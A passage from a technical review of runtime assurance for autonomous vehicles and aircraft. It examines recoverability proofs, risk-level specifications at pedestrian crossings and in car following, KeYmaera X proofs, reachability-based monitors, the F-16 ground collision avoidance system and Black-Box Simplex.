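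Two of the results contradict each other. In the scenario with thresholds 6, 4 and 2, the adjacent-level test failed for ticks that start and end at safe. By the definition, a tick that fails this test must pass through bad, and Nigam and Talcott interpret the failure the same way. But bad-adequacy rules out such ticks, and the program reported that bad-adequacy holds. Either one of the results is wrong or the program tested something other than the printed definitions.

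The program reported within about a second per scenario that no tick skips safe. With thresholds of 3, 2 and 1 and no bounds, this is false for some of the speeds and accelerations in the scenario's description. A car at 0.4 m/s with 3 seconds to spare can accelerate to 0.6 m/s in one tick, which leaves it 1.9 seconds and takes it from safer to unsafe. An example in the paper's appendix restricts the starting speed to between 2 and 10 m/s, where this jump is impossible. If the tests used that range, the result is correct, but the proof does not cover recoveries that begin at lower speeds.

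Lee and Bae apply the same combination of Maude and an SMT solver to networks of factory controllers. When several controllers run at once, their steps can interleave in exponentially many orders. Lee and Bae's program explores only one order when the order doesn't affect the outcome, and it was about ten times as fast as SpaceEx, an established verification tool. Exploring fewer orders would help with scenarios that involve many vehicles, but it would not help much with the timeouts above, where the solver had trouble with the arithmetic for only two cars.

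### Interactive proof

The main alternative is to write a proof and have a computer check each step. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that checks proofs in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about programs that interact with continuous motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with a very simple car. Its position *p* must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity *v* directly at least once every *T* seconds. The controller may choose any velocity for which *p* + *T*·*v* > 0.

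The proof uses the invariant *p* > 0. When the controller chooses *v*, the invariant holds, and after any time *s* up to *T* the car is at *p* + *s*·*v*. If *v* is positive, this is greater than *p*. If *v* is negative, it is at least *p* + *T*·*v*, which is positive. The invariant therefore holds until the next choice and, by induction, for ever. The proof covers every starting position, every instant between checks and runs of any length. It also holds for every value of *T*, whereas a designer who changed the period from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds would have to rerun Nigam and Talcott's program.

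Prebet and colleagues use the same method to prove that a car on a single lane never collides with another car, however long the trip. The proof holds even if the time between the controller's decisions varies, as long as it stays below *T*, and even if the other car changes its acceleration at any moment.

Leaving the period as a symbol can also reveal its upper limit. Slagel and colleagues consider a drone that follows another and brakes at a rate *A* when it gets too close. They could prove safety only for periods of at most (*V*max − *V*min)/*A*, the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is 2 seconds. In another example, two drones fly towards each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways by a distance *D*. The period must be shorter than √(2*D*/*A*), the time this manoeuvre takes.

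The drawback is that a person has to find the invariant and guide the prover through the cases. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports on proofs for a controller in Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars. The team had to redo existing proofs from scratch because the current version of KeYmaera X no longer included some commands they relied on. Parts of the safety proof needed separate cases for positive and negative acceleration, followed by algebra. The proof that the vehicle can reach its target needed three cases for different initial speeds.

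Nigam and Talcott present automation as the advantage of their method over KeYmaera X, but language models have since reduced that advantage. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X, read the error messages and try again. They chose five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's built-in automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it worked from a full list of its earlier attempts, and all five when it wrote itself a summary after each attempt. Each proof took at most eight runs and cost at most $24. A human expert had needed about three days for the cooling system. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof.

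### Certificates for automatic results

An automatic search offers less protection against such mistakes. Nigam and Talcott's proofs depend on Z3 being right whenever it reports that no solution exists, and on their own program giving Z3 the right problem to solve. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) addresses the same problem for another family of tools, which calculate a region containing every state a system can pass through during a given time. It uses the tool's result to build a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

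In one example of the check, a quantity *x* starts at a value *z* between 1 and 1.25 and grows at the rate *x*² for an eighth of a second. A tool generates a candidate band for *x*, within 0.125 of the polynomial *z* + *z*²*t*, where *t* is time. The checker calculates the range of growth rates possible for a path in this band and integrates them. The resulting paths differ from the polynomial by between −0.047 and 0.082. Since this range lies inside the band, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true path stays in the band for every starting value and at every instant.

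Qian and Platzer prove that their method can certify any correct result of this type, with a small allowance for rounding. They built one checker in KeYmaera X and a faster one in the proof language Lean 4, which certified safety properties from a recent competition for verification tools. In the process, they found errors that could make two existing tools report false results as proved. Their certificates apply to polynomial equations over a fixed length of time. That would be enough for the motion within a single recovery, but longer runs would require an induction like Nigam and Talcott's.

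## When the levels of safety merge

Whether a system passes the test for recoverability depends partly on where the designer draws the borders between risk levels. If they are badly placed, a fallback that keeps the car safe can still fail the test. This happened with Nigam and Talcott's first specification for the pedestrian crossing, in which the levels become almost indistinguishable when the car moves slowly.

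### Levels that shrink with speed

In this specification, each level begins at the car's stopping distance plus a time gap multiplied by its speed. With braking at 8 m/s² and gaps of 3, 2 and 1 seconds, a car at distance *d* and speed *v* is at

- safer if *d* ≥ *v*²/16 + 3*v*;
- safe if *v*²/16 + 2*v* ≤ *d* < *v*²/16 + 3*v*;
- unsafe if *v*²/16 + *v* ≤ *d* < *v*²/16 + 2*v*;
- bad if *d* < *v*²/16 + *v*.

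| Speed | Safer begins at | Safe begins at | Unsafe begins at | Width of safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 36.25 m | 26.25 m | 16.25 m | 10 m |
| 1 m/s | 3.06 m | 2.06 m | 1.06 m | 1 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The safe and unsafe bands are each as wide as the distance the car covers in one second. When the car is stopped, the bands have no width, so all three borders lie at the edge of the crossing. A distance sensor with an error of 20 cm can easily distinguish safe from unsafe at 10 m/s, but not at 0.2 m/s.

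Nigam and Talcott base the levels on a measure called time to zebra, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines as the time until a road user reaches the crossing. Such measures divide distance by speed, so at low speed they are very sensitive to small changes in speed. A car 0.5 m from the crossing reaches it in 2.5 seconds at 0.2 m/s, but in 1.25 seconds at 0.4 m/s. At full acceleration, the car gains that 0.2 m/s in a single tick.

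During that tick the car moves only 3 cm, but the border of "safer" moves from 0.60 m to 1.21 m. A slow car can therefore change level several times while hardly moving. For example, a car standing 20 cm from the crossing is at "safer". After one tick of full acceleration it is 19 cm away and travelling at 0.2 m/s, which counts as "bad", although it could stop in 2.5 mm.

### A counterexample half a metre from the crossing

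With this specification, Nigam and Talcott's program took 34 seconds to refute recovery in four ticks and 115 seconds to refute recovery in five. The counterexample they describe is a very slow car about 0.5 m from the crossing. At that distance, the safe level covers only speeds between about 0.17 and 0.25 m/s. Slower cars are at the safer level, and cars above 0.49 m/s are at the bad level. One tick of full braking can change the speed by 0.8 m/s, ten times the width of the safe range.

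The paper does not include the full run, so it is unclear how the fallback failed. Under the formula, a stopped car counts as safer, and steady braking at 0.5 m/s² or more would stop a car travelling at 0.25 m/s within five ticks. If the recovery began at that speed, either the fallback braked more gently than this or the model has a feature that the paper does not describe. In any case, the car was in little danger, since it could have stopped in 4 mm.

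The paper's appendix gives a range of initial speeds of 2 to 10 m/s, instead of the scenario's 0 to 10 m/s. The counterexample cannot have come from that range, so the search for recoverability must have included slower cars. A car at the safe level travelling at 2 m/s is at least 4.25 m from the crossing and covers only 1.25 m in five ticks, even at full acceleration. Faster cars end up even further away.

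But as the previous section showed, a tick can skip the level "safe" for some of those slower cars, so neither range fits both results. Extending the argument from one recovery to runs of any length requires both results to hold for the same set of cars.

### Do the levels merge at great distances?

Nigam and Talcott's formulas do not support their claim that the levels also become the same when the distance is too large. The borders between levels depend only on speed, and at the scenario's top speed the outermost border is 36.25 m from the crossing. A car further away than that is at the safer level whatever its speed, and its distance does not narrow the bands between safer and bad.

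The claim could refer to the borders' relative positions at very high speeds, where the stopping distance matters more than the time gaps. At 100 m/s, the safer level would begin at 925 m and the safe level at 825 m, a difference of only 12%. But the difference in metres keeps growing with speed, and no car in the scenario travels that fast.

### Counting slow cars as safer

The repair is to widen the definition of safer. A car now also counts as safer if its speed is below a constant *v*low or its distance is above a constant *d*far:

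*d* > *v*²/16 + 3*v*  or  *v* < *v*low  or  *d* > *d*far.

Nigam and Talcott suggest a *v*low below pedestrian speed, which is 1 to 4 m/s in their scenario. If *v*low is 1 m/s, a recovery can begin only at 1 m/s or more, where the safe band is at least a metre wide. The fallback can also complete a recovery by slowing the car below 1 m/s. With this change, the program proved that the fallback always recovers in five ticks.

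The rule for distant cars has no effect if *d*far is 36.25 m or more. A smaller value, such as 30 m, would leave the primary controller in charge of some fast cars that the original formula assigns to the fallback.

The repair causes ticks from safe to safer to break adjacent-level adequacy, as the adequacy tests showed. Nigam and Talcott suggest that an analysis of recoverability could merge these two levels, since the monitor would still detect a fall to unsafe or bad. But the monitor hands over control when it finds the car at the safe level, so merging the levels would remove the signal for handover.

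A bigger problem is that the repaired definition of "safer" overlaps with the other levels, although the general definition assigns every state exactly one level. A car at 0.9 m/s and 0.5 m from the crossing is now both "safer", because it is slow, and "bad", because "bad" extends to 0.95 m at that speed. The printed repair changes only "safer", so the designer has to decide which level takes priority.

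Giving priority to the "safer" level is dangerous because a car moving at 0.9 m/s, 5 cm from the crossing, would count as "safer" and stay under the primary controller, even though it needs 5.06 cm to stop. Giving priority to the "bad" level makes the two levels adjacent at low speeds, with no level between them to trigger the handover.

Even where the car has room to stop, it can jump from safer to bad when it reaches 1 m/s. Suppose safer has priority and a car is waiting 0.6 m from the crossing when the primary controller accelerates fully. At the next four checks the car is slower than 1 m/s and counts as safer. At the fifth it has reached 1 m/s and is 0.35 m away, so it counts as bad. It has not counted as safe at any check. The run violates the specification, although the car could still stop in 6.25 cm.

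This jump breaks the no-skip condition, so the five-tick proof does not cover runs in which a car sets off again close to the crossing. A search restricted to initial speeds above 2 m/s would not have included such a car.

### Keeping the borders apart at rest

Another way to deal with low speeds is to add a standstill distance, as some car-following models do. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) requires a gap of at least

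*s*min + *v*·*t*r + (*v*² − *v*l²)/(2*β*),

where *v*l is the speed of the car ahead, *t*r the reaction delay and *β* the braking deceleration of both cars. When both cars stand still, the required gap is *s*min instead of zero. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a standstill distance of 2 m in its safe distance. It also replaces separate risk levels with a score that rises from 0 at a safe distance to 1 at an unsafe one.

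If a designer adds the same distance to all three borders of the crossing levels, the borders still meet when the car is at rest, only further from the crossing. Adding a different distance to each border, such as 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m, keeps the bands half a metre wide at rest, but some cars then cannot recover by stopping. For example, at 0.1 m/s, safe begins 1.20 m from the crossing and safer begins at 1.80 m, so a car 1.25 m away is at safe. The fallback stops it almost at once, still about 1.25 m away. For a car at rest, safer begins at 1.5 m, so the car remains at safe until it reverses or the primary controller moves it.

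The original specification avoids this problem because its borders merge. Braking cannot increase the car's distance from the crossing, so it can reduce the risk level only by moving the borders closer to the crossing. If the fallback can only brake, every car it stops must therefore count as safer. The designer then needs a separate rule for setting off again, such as keeping the fallback in control until the pedestrian has crossed.

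### Recovery results at the crossing

Nigam and Talcott tested the crossing mostly with simple, cautious fallbacks. In the table below, "slow-car rule" refers to the whole repair, including its rule for large distances.

| Time gaps | Slow-car rule | Largest sensor error | 4 ticks | 5 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 s | no | none | refuted (34 s) | refuted (115 s) |
| 3, 2, 1 s | yes | none | refuted (27 s) | proved (621 s) |
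| 5, 2, 1 s | yes | none | refuted (27 s) | refuted (93 s) |
| 3, 2, 1 s | yes | 50% | not tested | refuted (103 s) |
| 3, 2, 1 s | yes | 33% | not tested | refuted (104 s) |
| 3, 2, 1 s | yes | 12.5% | not tested | proved (637 s) |
| 3, 2, 1 s | yes | 10% | not tested | proved (734 s) |

The second and third rows match the earlier hand calculations, in which even full braking from 10 m/s needed five and eight ticks.

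In the last four rows, the pedestrian's measured position can be off by up to a fixed percentage of the pedestrian's distance from the car. The fallback uses this measurement to decide how hard to brake. With a 50% error, a pedestrian who is 26.25 m away may appear to be 39.4 m away. A car moving at 10 m/s would then be at the lower edge of the "safe" level but appear to be well inside "safer".

The percentages are upper limits, so a proof for errors of up to 12.5% also covers errors of up to 10% if the fallback is the same. Nigam and Talcott tested nothing between 12.5% and 33%, so the largest tolerable error could be anywhere in that range.

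### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For a car that follows another, Nigam and Talcott take their main levels from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed these rules at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They start from the worst case, in which the lead car brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates for its whole response time *ρ* and only then starts to brake. The safe distance is

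*d*min = max(0, *v*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v* + *a*·*ρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*l²/(2*b*l)).

Here *v* and *v*l are the speeds of the follower and the lead car, *a* is the follower's maximum acceleration, *b* is the braking it guarantees, and *b*l is the lead car's hardest braking. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the lead car covers.

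Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites example values of 0.3 seconds for *ρ*, 2 m/s² for *a*, 4 m/s² for *b* and 8 m/s² for *b*l. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the safe distance is then about 70 m. Most of this distance is needed because the follower brakes gently. If it braked at 8 m/s² instead, 11.4 m would be enough.

If the lead car brakes harder than *b*l, the guarantee no longer holds. But a very high *b*l makes the follower treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set such values.

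When the gap is smaller than the safe distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous and require a proper response. For up to *ρ* seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. They prove by induction that a follower obeying this rule never hits the lead car, as long as the lead car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*l.

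A dangerous situation therefore precedes an accident, and the fallback acts during that situation. If any gap below the safe distance counts as bad, as in the two-level reading that Nigam and Talcott reject, the fallback has no state to recover from. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) also uses only two classes, RSS-safe and RSS-dangerous, which is enough when the dangerous class calls for a response instead of counting as a failure.

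Hasuo fits the rules into runtime assurance by having the monitor hand over control when the gap is about to fall below the safe distance. The fallback then carries out the proper response, and the primary controller may resume once the gap is large enough again. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) prove in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* that such an arrangement is safe. In their model, the monitor interrupts the primary controller at the instant the condition fails, so the fallback takes over exactly when the gap equals the safe distance.

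A monitor that checks only once per tick may detect the violation only after the car has passed the border, so it needs a band between safer and bad that is wide enough for one tick of travel. Nigam and Talcott's borders for response times of one, two and three ticks create such bands, each about 3.8 m wide in the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s that can both brake at 8 m/s².

These bands also narrow at low speed. When both cars stand still, the borders are 1.25, 5 and 11.25 cm. But each band is exactly wide enough for the worst-case tick. Suppose the follower is at the border of the "safer" level, 11.36 m behind the lead car, and accelerates fully while the lead car brakes fully. One tick later the gap is 11.31 m, which is exactly where the "safe" level begins for the new speeds. If both cars keep to their assumed limits, the follower cannot skip the "safe" level in one tick at any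 speed. The crossing levels lack this property because they are based on fixed time gaps and do not depend on how much the car can accelerate in a tick.

Eberhart and colleagues require the condition to hold robustly, that is, with some margin, before control returns to the primary controller. This margin serves the same purpose as an extra level between handover and return. They also show two ways to prevent the controllers from alternating forever. A counter can limit how many times the primary controller regains control, or a timer can keep the fallback in charge for a minimum period each time and stop returning control after a fixed total time. In both cases the fallback may end up in charge permanently. This suits a manoeuvre that ends, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, but not a car that is supposed to keep driving.

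### Recovery results for car following

Nigam and Talcott tested two kinds of levels for car following, one based on time gaps and one on the safe distance.

| Levels | Fallback | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gaps 3, 2, 1 | cautious | 5 ticks | refuted (12 s) |
| Time gaps 6, 4, 2 | cautious | 5 ticks | refuted (11 s) |
| Time gaps 7, 5, 1 | cautious | 5 ticks | refuted (12 s) |
| Safe distance, lead car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | cautious | 2 ticks | refuted (5 s) |
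| Same | cautious | 3 ticks | refuted (81 s) |
| Same | cautious | 4 ticks | refuted (1,126 s) |
| Same | full braking | 2 ticks | proved (38 s) |
| Safe distance, lead car brakes at up to 2 m/s² | cautious | 2 ticks | proved (43 s) |

They report no recovery result for a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s².

Nigam and Talcott suggest that the levels based on time gaps probably need a more sophisticated fallback. Based on a rough calculation, the deadline seems to be the problem instead. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and each level begins at the time gap multiplied by the speed. With gaps of 3 and 2 seconds, the safer level begins at 90 m and the safe level at 60 m. Full braking is the most any controller could do with the same brakes. From 60 m, five ticks of it slow the follower to 26 m/s, and the safer level then begins at 78 m. If the lead car holds its speed, the gap has grown only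 to 61 m. If the borders also include the stopping distance, as at the crossing, the follower still falls 3 m short of the safer level.

Of the two proofs in the table, only the one for a lead car that brakes at up to 2 m/s² extends to runs of any length. The adequacy tests for 5 m/s² timed out.

Both proofs also give reason to doubt the formula. Hasuo stresses that its derivation requires the follower's assumed braking to be weaker than the lead car's hardest braking. In these two scenarios it is stronger, because the follower can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and the lead car at 24 m/s, and the lead car brakes at 5 m/s². The follower can stop in 56.25 m and the lead car in 57.6 m, so with no delay the formula requires no gap. But the gap shrinks by 6 m during the first two seconds, while the follower is still the faster car. A follower 5 m behind would hit the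 lead car even if it braked fully at once, yet at these speeds its level is "unsafe", one above "bad".

The two-tick deadline is also doubtful if the lead car keeps braking. At the same speeds, the safe range extends from 6.2 to 10 m. A follower that starts 8 m behind and brakes fully is 6.9 m behind after two ticks, but the safer range then begins at 8.3 m.

A sign error in the printed formula may explain why the program produced a different result. The formula either subtracts the follower's braking distance or adds the lead car's, depending on whether decelerations are entered as positive or negative numbers. If it adds the lead car's, the required distances are more than 100 m, and the follower in this example does reach safer in two ticks. The follower also reaches safer in two ticks under the original formula if the lead car holds its speed during the recovery. The paper does not make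 clear which version the program used or how the lead car behaved.

### Three causes of a failed proof

These experiments failed for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The fallback may be too weak. The simplest check is to repeat the test with the strongest manoeuvre the machine can perform. Full braking passed this test for a lead car that brakes at up to 5 m/s². If the model is right, the engineer should replace the fallback and keep the specification.

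If even the strongest manoeuvre fails, the specification may be at fault. It may require more than the hardware can do, as the four-tick deadline at the crossing did. It may also assign a high risk level to states that are not dangerous, such as those of the slow car half a metre away. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to examine the counterexample and work out whether the machine could still have avoided an accident. A specification can also be too lenient and let a proof succeed for a car that is about to crash, so the engineer should check successful proofs in the same way.

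A timeout may mean only that the solver is too slow. Every tick adds new symbols for positions and speeds, and the constraints multiply some of these symbols together. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the classical method for deciding such constraints, can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of symbols. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) is part of ongoing work to speed up related methods.

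In the car-following results, the solver took 5 seconds to refute the cautious fallback for two ticks, 81 for three and 1,126 for four. If the time kept growing about fourteenfold per tick, a five-tick test would take more than four hours, exceeding the one-hour limit. Coarser levels, a simpler model or a proof by hand may succeed when the solver runs out of time. But a timeout produces no counterexample, so a weak fallback or a faulty specification can also go unnoticed.

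## Checking recoverability while the system runs

A proof completed before deployment can establish which states are recoverable, but during operation the monitor still has to check at every tick whether the next state is one of them. It can compare the state with a region that engineers computed in advance, or it can compute the answer at run time. The run-time computation takes more computing power, but it can accept more states as recoverable and account for conditions that nobody knew at design time.

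### A region computed in advance

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass with position *p* and velocity *v*, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies the acceleration −*p* − *v*, like a spring with a damper. To find a region that the mass never leaves, they use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling under the fallback. Theirs is

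*L* = 1.2*p*² + 0.2*pv* + 1.1*v*².

Under the fallback, *p* changes at the rate *v* and *v* at the rate −*p* − *v*. Substituting these rates shows that *L* changes at the rate −0.2*p*² − 2*v*², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with *L* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that extends to 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it lies inside the safe set. To leave the ellipse, the mass would have to raise *L* above 1, but *L* can only fall. The ellipse is therefore forward invariant, and every state in it is recoverable. (This assumes that the actuator can deliver the acceleration the fallback asks for, which is at most 1.27 inside the ellipse.)

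For a linear system, engineers can find a Lyapunov function by solving a matrix equation. If the state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* under the fallback, they choose a positive-definite matrix *Q* and solve *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q* for *P*. The function *x*ᵀ*Px* then falls at the rate *x*ᵀ*Qx*. Nonlinear systems need a computer search, which becomes intractable for machines with many variables.

Once engineers have the ellipse, the test costs only a few multiplications per tick. The monitor accepts a command if *L* is at most 1 in the predicted next state. Hobbs and colleagues test the current state instead and start the fallback a small distance *ε* inside the edge. (They print this inequality the wrong way round. As printed, the fallback would act deep inside the ellipse and the primary controller near its edge.)

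The ellipse covers 69% of the safe set and leaves out some recoverable states. If the mass is at −0.9 and moving inwards at 0.9, *L* is 1.70, so the monitor hands control to the fallback. But this state is recoverable, because the fallback would bring the mass into the ellipse after 0.43 units of time without a violation on the way.

### Simulating the fallback

A monitor can admit such states by simulating the fallback at every tick, as in the model predictive shielding described earlier. The simulation starts from the predicted next state and runs for a fixed time *T*. The monitor accepts the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a region known to be forward invariant, such as the ellipse.

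With *T* = 0, this is the same as the region test. A longer simulation can compensate for a smaller region. Hobbs and colleagues add that simulation works better in a changing environment, because the monitor only has to update the simulation's parameters, whereas engineers would have to recompute a region.

The guarantee depends on the model, and prediction errors tend to grow with *T*. The simulation also produces only a finite number of points, so a path could leave the safe set between two of them. Designers can prevent this by using smaller steps or keeping a margin from the edge of the safe set.

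### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, whose fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts the recovery at the last instant. To time this correctly, it has to predict the pull-up and determine that a recovery started now would clear the ground but one started slightly later might not. Asia Times reports that the pilot regains control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

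In the May 2016 incident described earlier, the instructor three times ordered the unconscious student to recover, first at 12,500 feet. The system took over at about the third call. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet per second on average, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate, waiting another second would have used at least 30% of the remaining height.

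That incident was the fourth confirmed save, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). Two undated sources give slightly different later totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* web page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast of 14 aircraft and 10 people saved over the F-16's remaining life, so both pilot totals already exceed the forecast.

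AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The number of saves is not enough to confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, which matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that acted much earlier would keep interrupting them.

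### Replacing one path with a set

A monitor that simulates a single path without disturbances can accept a state from which the system may not recover. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.02 per tick acts on the scalar system with growth factor 1.48, whose fallback can push inward by up to 0.3. From 0.6, the simulated state moves to 0.588, 0.570, 0.544 and eventually zero, so the monitor accepts 0.6. If the disturbance always pushes outward, the state instead moves to 0.608, 0.620, 0.637 and leaves the safe set on the ninth tick. The disturbance lowers the limit of recoverability from 0.625 to 0.28/0.48 = 0.583, which is below the starting state of 0.6.

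Online reachability deals with this by computing, for each moment of the recovery, a set that contains every state the system could be in. Abate and colleagues use these sets in a simple switching test for the spacecraft with the limited line of sight. The monitor first bounds the states the spacecraft could reach in 0.6 seconds under the pilot's current command, then the states it could reach from there over the next 15 seconds under the fallback. It accepts the command only if every set contains only safe states and the last set lies entirely inside the small verified region.

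Computing such sets is usually too slow for a control loop. Abate and colleagues enclose each set in a box and track only two opposite corners. For each variable, they find the values of the other variables and the disturbance that would make that variable fall fastest, and they move the box's lower edge at that rate. They move the upper edge at the fastest rate of rise, found the same way. A single simulation with twice as many variables as the original system then produces boxes that contain every possible path. The monitor computed 156 boxes in about a millisecond, and the spacecraft's controller needed a new command every tenth of a second.

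However, a box may also contain states that the system can never reach. If the set of reachable states is curved or tilted, the box around it is too big. The next box must also cover everything reachable from the extra states, so the error accumulates. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it can make the monitor reject recoverable states.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, apply the method to two 700-gram drones that fly in the same vertical plane. The fallback imitates springs and dampers that hold the drones a metre apart horizontally and vertically. In each cycle, the monitor searches the next second for a moment when the whole box would lie inside a small verified region. It then adjusts the primary controller's command by optimisation instead of switching, and uses the fallback's command only if the optimisation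 has no solution.

In the flight test, the primary controller sent both drones to the same point. The drones stopped on either side of it, a safe distance apart. One cycle of the monitor usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, fast enough for a control loop that ran 100 times a second. To save time, the monitor checked only nine moments per cycle, most of them close to the one that had given the best result in the previous cycle.

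The method will not extend easily to many drones, because the monitor evaluates every corner of a box, and a box in *n* variables has 2ⁿ corners. Two drones need eight variables and 256 corners, and a third drone in the same plane would raise this to 13 variables and 8,192 corners. The model also allowed for very little uncertainty. Its largest horizontal disturbance was 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², which for a 700-gram drone is a force of less than a millionth of a newton, weaker than any draught. The flight therefore shows that the computation is fast enough, but the formal guarantee almost certainly did not cover the conditions in the room.

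### Storing a safe sequence of commands

All these tests need a fallback that engineers have verified at least near its target. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their monitor always holds a sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each tick has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
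2. The fallback proposes a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor checks whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe if it carries out the whole sequence and then repeats the last command for ever. If so, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
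4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and deletes it from the sequence, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car is 7.5 m from the crossing at 10 m/s and the primary controller commands it to hold that speed. The fallback proposes to hold it for one tick, brake at 8 m/s² for twelve ticks and at 4 m/s² for one, and then apply zero acceleration. The simulated car stops 24 cm short of the crossing, so the monitor stores the sequence and the car holds its speed for a tick. If the fallback then develops a fault and proposes full acceleration, the monitor rejects the proposal and sends the next stored command, which is to brake.

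Safety follows by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state, then after the system executes one command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the next state. The monitor replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one. The system therefore stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided that it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the monitor's check is correct.

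A monitor that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem on when the primary controller keeps full control. Each of the controller's commands must lead to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists, the fallback must find such a sequence whenever there is one, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe sequence. A poor fallback therefore reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe.

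Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The fallback used neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft and adapted to larger groups. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced long detours and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. Fifteen aircraft passed each other in a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed, with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet.

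Their laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, and a sequence that gets them all safely past each other may well last longer. A timeout would not endanger the aircraft, because the system would continue the stored sequence, but the primary controller would no longer control them.

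A stored sequence also cannot react to disturbances. In the scalar system with growth factor 1.48, any disturbance grows by 48% per tick unless the fallback measures the new state and corrects it. No fixed sequence can keep that system safe permanently, so the monitor could never accept one. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the sequence in a region where a simple, proven controller can stabilise the system, which means that some part of the fallback still has to be verified for such systems.

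### Late and needless handovers

A monitor can hand over too late, when the state is no longer recoverable, or needlessly, when the primary controller could safely have continued. In the scalar system with a disturbance of up to 0.02, a monitor that ignores the disturbance accepts states up to 0.625, although those above 0.583 are unrecoverable. A monitor that allows for a disturbance of 0.06 accepts states only up to 0.5, so it hands over needlessly between 0.5 and 0.583. A designer who knows only that the true disturbance bound lies between 0.02 and 0.06 must assume 0.06 to be safe.

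Better analysis can reduce needless handovers without delaying necessary ones. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose trusted region grows during operation. When a command would take the system out of the region, the monitor hands control to the fallback as usual. A program then analyses what the fallback would have done from the state the command would have produced. If it can prove the fallback safe there, it adds that state and all those reachable from it to the region, and the monitor no longer intervenes there. If the proof fails, the program looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. The program makes fewer new proofs as the region comes to cover the states the primary controller usually visits.

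### Learning when to switch

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common monitor design can hand over control too late. The monitor simulates the primary controller and switches to the backup controller only when the simulated path becomes unsafe. In the paper's counterexample, the primary controller moves the system to a state that is still safe but from which both controllers lead to an accident. Simulating further ahead does not solve the problem, because the path to the accident can always be longer than the simulation.

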